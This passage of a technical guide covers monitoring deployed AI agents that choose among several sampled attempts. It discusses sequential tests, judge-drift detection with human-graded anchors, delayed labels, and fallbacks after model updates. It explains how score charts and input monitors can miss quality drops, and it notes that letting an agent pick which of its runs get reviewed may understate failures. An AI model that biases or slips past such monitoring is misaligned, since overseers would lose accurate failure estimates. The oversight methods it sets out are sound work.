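Resetting the budgets takes the most runs when the base model changes. Effort changes the base policy, so the operator should first test the effort levels again, as Anthropic advises for each new Claude model. Testing five levels with one run on each of 500 tasks takes 2,500 runs, and a pool of 16 attempts per task at the chosen level takes 8,000 more. A full pool at every level would take 40,000. Choosing the level first takes fewer runs, but it could miss a lower level that works better once the agent selects among several attempts.

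The new measurement should cover a representative set of tasks. Retesting only the tasks likely to get worse would take fewer tests, but *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no signal that reliably identifies those tasks across updates.

### Grading live decisions

Live tasks rarely come with hidden tests, so the trusted measure is usually an expert's review or a later outcome, such as whether a patch had to be reverted. At ten minutes each, 50 reviews a day take one person about eight hours. The operator should choose the runs to review at random, before seeing how they turned out. Reviewing only runs that drew complaints will overstate the failure rate, and letting the agent pick the runs may understate it.

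An operator can check whether selection still helps by comparing quality at the cap with quality at n = 1. If quality falls equally at both, the problem is probably in the tasks or the base model. If the gap between them shrinks, selection has become less useful. The overall failure rate doesn't distinguish these cases, because it can rise when tasks become harder even if the scorer works as well as ever.

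An operator can test directly whether selection still helps by assigning a random share of reversible tasks to n = 1. If selection adds about nine points, as it did for Raghavendra and colleagues' bug-fixing agent, detecting the gain with 80% power takes about 430 graded tasks in each group. Running 5% of tasks at n = 1 would lower the agent's average quality by about half a point.

If the agent chooses among whole runs in a sandbox, the operator can make this comparison without giving any customer a randomly picked run. For each task in the sample, the reviewer grades the winner and one candidate picked at random from the same set. The random pick has the same expected quality as a single draw. Comparing results on the same task is also more precise. If the winner and the random pick differ in quality on 20% of tasks, about 170 tasks are enough, which takes 340 grades instead of 860.

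The agent can test a larger budget in the same way. On some tasks, it draws twice as many candidates as the budget allows but still submits the winner from the first half. The reviewer then grades both that winner and the winner from the full set. Comparing the grades can show that a cap has become too low, which a failure alarm would miss.

### Why an alarm on scores misses a fall in quality

Many operators already chart the scorer's output because it takes no extra work, but the chart can stay flat while quality drops sharply. As with the stopping rules described earlier, the scores alone can't show whether the scorer is still right.

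Monitoring the inputs has a similar weakness. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tracked 22 input features of a classifier that predicts whether people will seek mental-health treatment. Alarms occasionally went off before anything had changed, and they didn't match the size of the real change. The three features that mattered most to the classifier showed no detectable shift. Charts of scores and inputs can still help an operator decide when to grade more runs, but they can't replace grading.

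A language model can do some of the grading, but then this judge may change as well as the agent. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two kinds of change with a fixed set of "anchors", which are examples that people have already graded. The current judge regrades one anchor at regular intervals. A decline in the agent can't affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones changes, the judge must have changed.

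Li runs one test on the anchors and another on live work. If both raise an alarm within a set window, the method attributes the alarms to the judge, because a changed judge makes the live grades unreliable. The method correctly identified a silent change of judge version in all 60 runs. When a stricter prompt changed the judge's live grades as well, it was correct in 110 of 120 runs.

The anchors can still miss two kinds of scorer failure. A judge can reorder the candidates without changing its average gap from the human grades. According to *PromptOps* (2026), an unchanged judge can also drift from human standards because the cases it scores have changed. An operator therefore has to keep adding recent tasks to the human-graded set.

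### A test that can run every day

If an operator runs an ordinary significance test on the grades each morning, the chance of at least one false alarm grows with every test, because each has a 5% chance of producing one. Li applied a common version, a z-test on a rolling window, to streams of data in which nothing had changed, and 75% of them produced a false alarm.

A *sequential test* stays valid however often the operator looks. For pass/fail grades, a simple one works like a bet. Suppose the normal failure rate is 2% and the operator wants to detect a rise to 4%:

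1. Start with a stake of 1.
2. After each failure, multiply the stake by 0.04/0.02, which is 2.
3. After each success, multiply it by 0.96/0.98, which is about 0.98.
4. Raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

If the failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, or 5%.

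Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a more general test that doesn't require the operator to know either rate:

1. Choose a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, and the smallest increase that matters.
2. Use the original labelled runs to calculate an upper confidence limit for the old average loss.
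3. After each live grade, update a lower confidence limit for the current average loss. This limit has to be valid at every point in time simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the old upper limit by more than the chosen increase.

The chance of a false alarm is at most the sum of the error rates of the two limits. The test assumes independent tasks, so 30 nearly identical requests from one customer shouldn't count as 30 separate pieces of evidence. If the failure rate drifts, the test tracks its average since monitoring began, so a long good period can hide a recent rise in failures. For example, if the rate doubles from 2% to 4% after 60 good days, the average takes another 60 days to reach 3%. Restarting the test at each version change limits this effect.

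*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a language-model judge to reduce the number of human grades. The judge grades many runs, and a few human grades correct its average error. In one experiment with a small question-answering model, each step had one human-graded answer and 15 graded only by the judge. The true failure rate crossed the limit at step 280. The test raised an alarm at about step 530 with human grades alone and at about step 500 with the judge added.

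That saving is modest and depends on the judge. An agent's own scorer would probably be a poor judge, because nearly every winner has a high score, so the scores are little help in identifying which winners failed.

### How long a doubled failure rate goes unnoticed

Suppose the failure rate rises from 2% to 4% and the operator grades 50 runs a day. A typical day now has two failures and 48 successes, which together multiply the stake by 1.49. The stake reaches 20 after about 7.6 days, or 380 graded runs. No test with the same 5% limit on false alarms can be faster on average.

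This calculation assumes that the test starts on the day of the change. On a typical day at the old rate, there is one failure and the stake is multiplied by 0.73. After 30 of these days, the stake is about 0.00007, and recovering from there takes 32 days.

Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, which is to keep starting new tests and raise an alarm when any one of them does. If the operator starts one each day and sets the alarm threshold at 365 instead of 20, false alarms are at least a year apart on average. The alarm then comes about 15 days after a change, whenever the change happens. At 1,000 tasks a day, that delay allows about 300 extra failures.

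The delay grows if the operator isn't sure of the old rate. With 20 failures in 1,000 earlier runs, the estimate is 2%, but the upper 95% confidence limit is about 2.9%, and the test has to show that the new rate is higher than that. Zhang and colleagues give an approximate delay for the general test, in graded runs:

log(1/δ) / [λΔ − v(−log(1 − λ) − λ)].

Here δ is the false-alarm rate for the live grades, Δ is the gap between the new failure rate and the rate the test has to rule out, v is the variance of one grade (0.04 × 0.96), and λ is a tuning constant between 0 and 1. The table uses δ = 0.05 and the best λ, and again assumes the test starts on the day of the change.

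| Rate the test has to rule out | Delay with the pass/fail test | Delay with the general test |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 days | 15 days |
| 2.5% | 15 days | 26 days |
| 3% | 38 days | 54 days |

A larger set of baseline runs can therefore shorten the delay as much as grading more runs each day does. Grading 100 runs a day instead of 50 halves every figure in the table.

Pooling all tasks can hide a problem in one group of tasks. In Li's experiments, a single test over all topics never detected a mild decline in only one topic, while separate tests for each topic did. Separate tests each need a higher alarm threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same.

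### Labels that arrive late and harms that rarely appear

Some failures take weeks to surface. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) and *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) both prove that a sequential test can handle such delays if they are independent of the outcome. This condition often fails for agents. A customer may confirm a working patch the same day, while a subtle bug takes a month to appear, so the newest grades are mostly successes and the agent looks better than it is.

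One solution is to count every run, but only after a fixed wait, such as 14 days. This removes the bias from failures that appear within the 14 days, but lengthens the delay in the example from 15 days to 29. If labels take long enough, monitoring stops being useful. In the mental-health simulation, an alarm based on outcomes went off soon after the decline when labels were immediate, but never went off when they took a year.

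Rare harms are harder to track. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who grades 50 a day will see one about every 200 days. Detecting that the rate has doubled would take roughly 78,000 graded runs, or more than four years. For harms this rare, the operator has to rely on the np bound and watch for more common warning signs, such as deletions that a reviewer blocked. Grading every run that includes an irreversible action, plus a small random share of the others, also helps. The operator then has to weight each graded run by one over its chance of being graded when estimating the overall rate.

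### Adjusting a limit after every outcome

*Adaptive conformal inference* corrects a setting continuously instead of waiting for an alarm. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed it for prediction sets, which are ranges of answers meant to include the true one with a chosen frequency. Let α be the target error rate and a the current setting, where a lower a means a wider, safer range. After each outcome, the method updates the setting:

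new a = a + γ(α − error),

where the error is 1 if the range missed the true answer and 0 if it didn't. With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers a by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run error rate then approaches α with no assumptions about how the data change. If a starts at α, the average error over T outcomes is within (1 − α + γ)/(γT) of the target, which is 181/T here. At 50 outcomes a day, it takes about a year to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target. A step size of 0.05 cuts this to 38 days, but the setting then fluctuates much more.

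For agents, the method suits limits where stricter always means safer. *Green SARC* (2026) used it to predict upper limits on agents' costs that would hold 90% of the time. After the conversations got longer, limits from a fixed rule held 98.8% of the time and rejected work needlessly. The adaptive version brought the rate back to 90.0%.

Sample budgets don't fit this method as well, because reducing n isn't always safer. If harder tasks cause more failures and the scorer is good, the update would lower the cap, which would cause more failures and lower the cap again. Like conformal risk control, the method would also need a cap of 0. It would be better to use the method to set the confidence level at which the agent hands a task to a person.

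A good long-run average can also include a disastrous week. Khosravi and Huo (2026) make this objection in *Conformal Selective Acting*, using the example of a hospital whose contract limits errors in the answers it releases. Their method runs a separate sequential test for each possible confidence threshold. It releases answers using the most permissive threshold that has already passed its test, and releases nothing if none has passed. In their benchmarks, it was the only one of ten methods that stayed within the error limit and still released answers in every setting.

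An operator could test caps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in the same way. Khosravi and Huo assume that a looser threshold is never safer. That may not hold for sample caps, so each cap would have to pass its own test. Their method also needs an immediate automatic check of each answer, which many agents don't have.

### Resetting the cap without overfitting

An operator who retunes every month on the same 500 tasks will gradually fit the cap to those tasks. The half that Gui and colleagues hold out for checking is an independent test only until the operator has seen the result. If the scorer happens to work better on those tasks than on others, every later check on them will be misleading in the same way.

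Grading 50 live tasks a day gives an operator 1,500 new graded tasks a month, though choosing a new cap also requires grading the losing candidates. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a permanent set of tasks, which makes versions comparable, and a fresh set. The permanent set can show that an old problem has returned, and the operator should use the fresh set to choose the cap.

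Even with fresh tasks, repeated checks will eventually pass a bad cap by luck. If each of 12 monthly checks has a 5% chance of approving a cap that should fail, the chance of at least one mistake in the year can reach 46%. Khosravi and Huo keep the total at 5% by giving each new round of testing a smaller share of it. Round j gets 6/(π²j²) of the total, so the first three rounds get 3.0%, 0.76% and 0.34%. The number of harm-free runs needed grows only with the logarithm of 1 over the error rate, so the twelfth round needs about 2.4 times as many as the first.

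A team can also overfit through the other things it tunes. A team that tries 30 combinations of prompt, scorer and cap and keeps the one that does best on the hidden tests is running best-of-30 with those tests as the scorer. If all 30 are equally good and their estimates have independent errors with a standard error of two points, the winner will look about four points better than it is. An occasional expert review of new tasks that nobody uses for tuning gives a less biased estimate.

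### What to run while measuring again

When an upgrade is planned, the operator can keep the old model, scorer and cap running until the new measurement is ready. This fallback takes the least work, but it requires the vendor to keep the old version available.

That option isn't available after an unexplained alarm, because the old configuration may be the one failing. *Recursive Governance* (2026) is the strictest and requires suspending an agent as soon as its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes a new validation. Its two highest-risk tiers allow no exceptions. The rule is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but suspending most coding agents does more harm than the new version is likely to do.

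For reversible tasks, n = 1 is usually the better fallback. It removes the scorer's influence and reduces the compute needed to generate candidates, but the agent also loses any gain from selection. Raghavendra and colleagues' agent would solve about 94 fewer tasks a day out of 1,000, or roughly 1,300 fewer over two weeks. An agent that submits only what passes a strict check loses more. In the earlier example, such an agent would hand 70% of its tasks to people at n = 1, compared with 3% at n = 10.

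Irreversible actions also need human approval, in case the base policy itself has become more harmful. Approving all 1,000 daily tasks at five minutes each would take 83 hours. If 5% of tasks include an irreversible action, approving only those would take about four hours a day.

An operator who relies on complaints may also notice a problem too late, or not at all. During the Claude Code episode in spring 2026, Anthropic at first couldn't easily distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its internal use and evaluations didn't reproduce the problems. The changes responsible had reached different users at different times. A dated record of every configuration change would help an operator in that position decide what to roll back.
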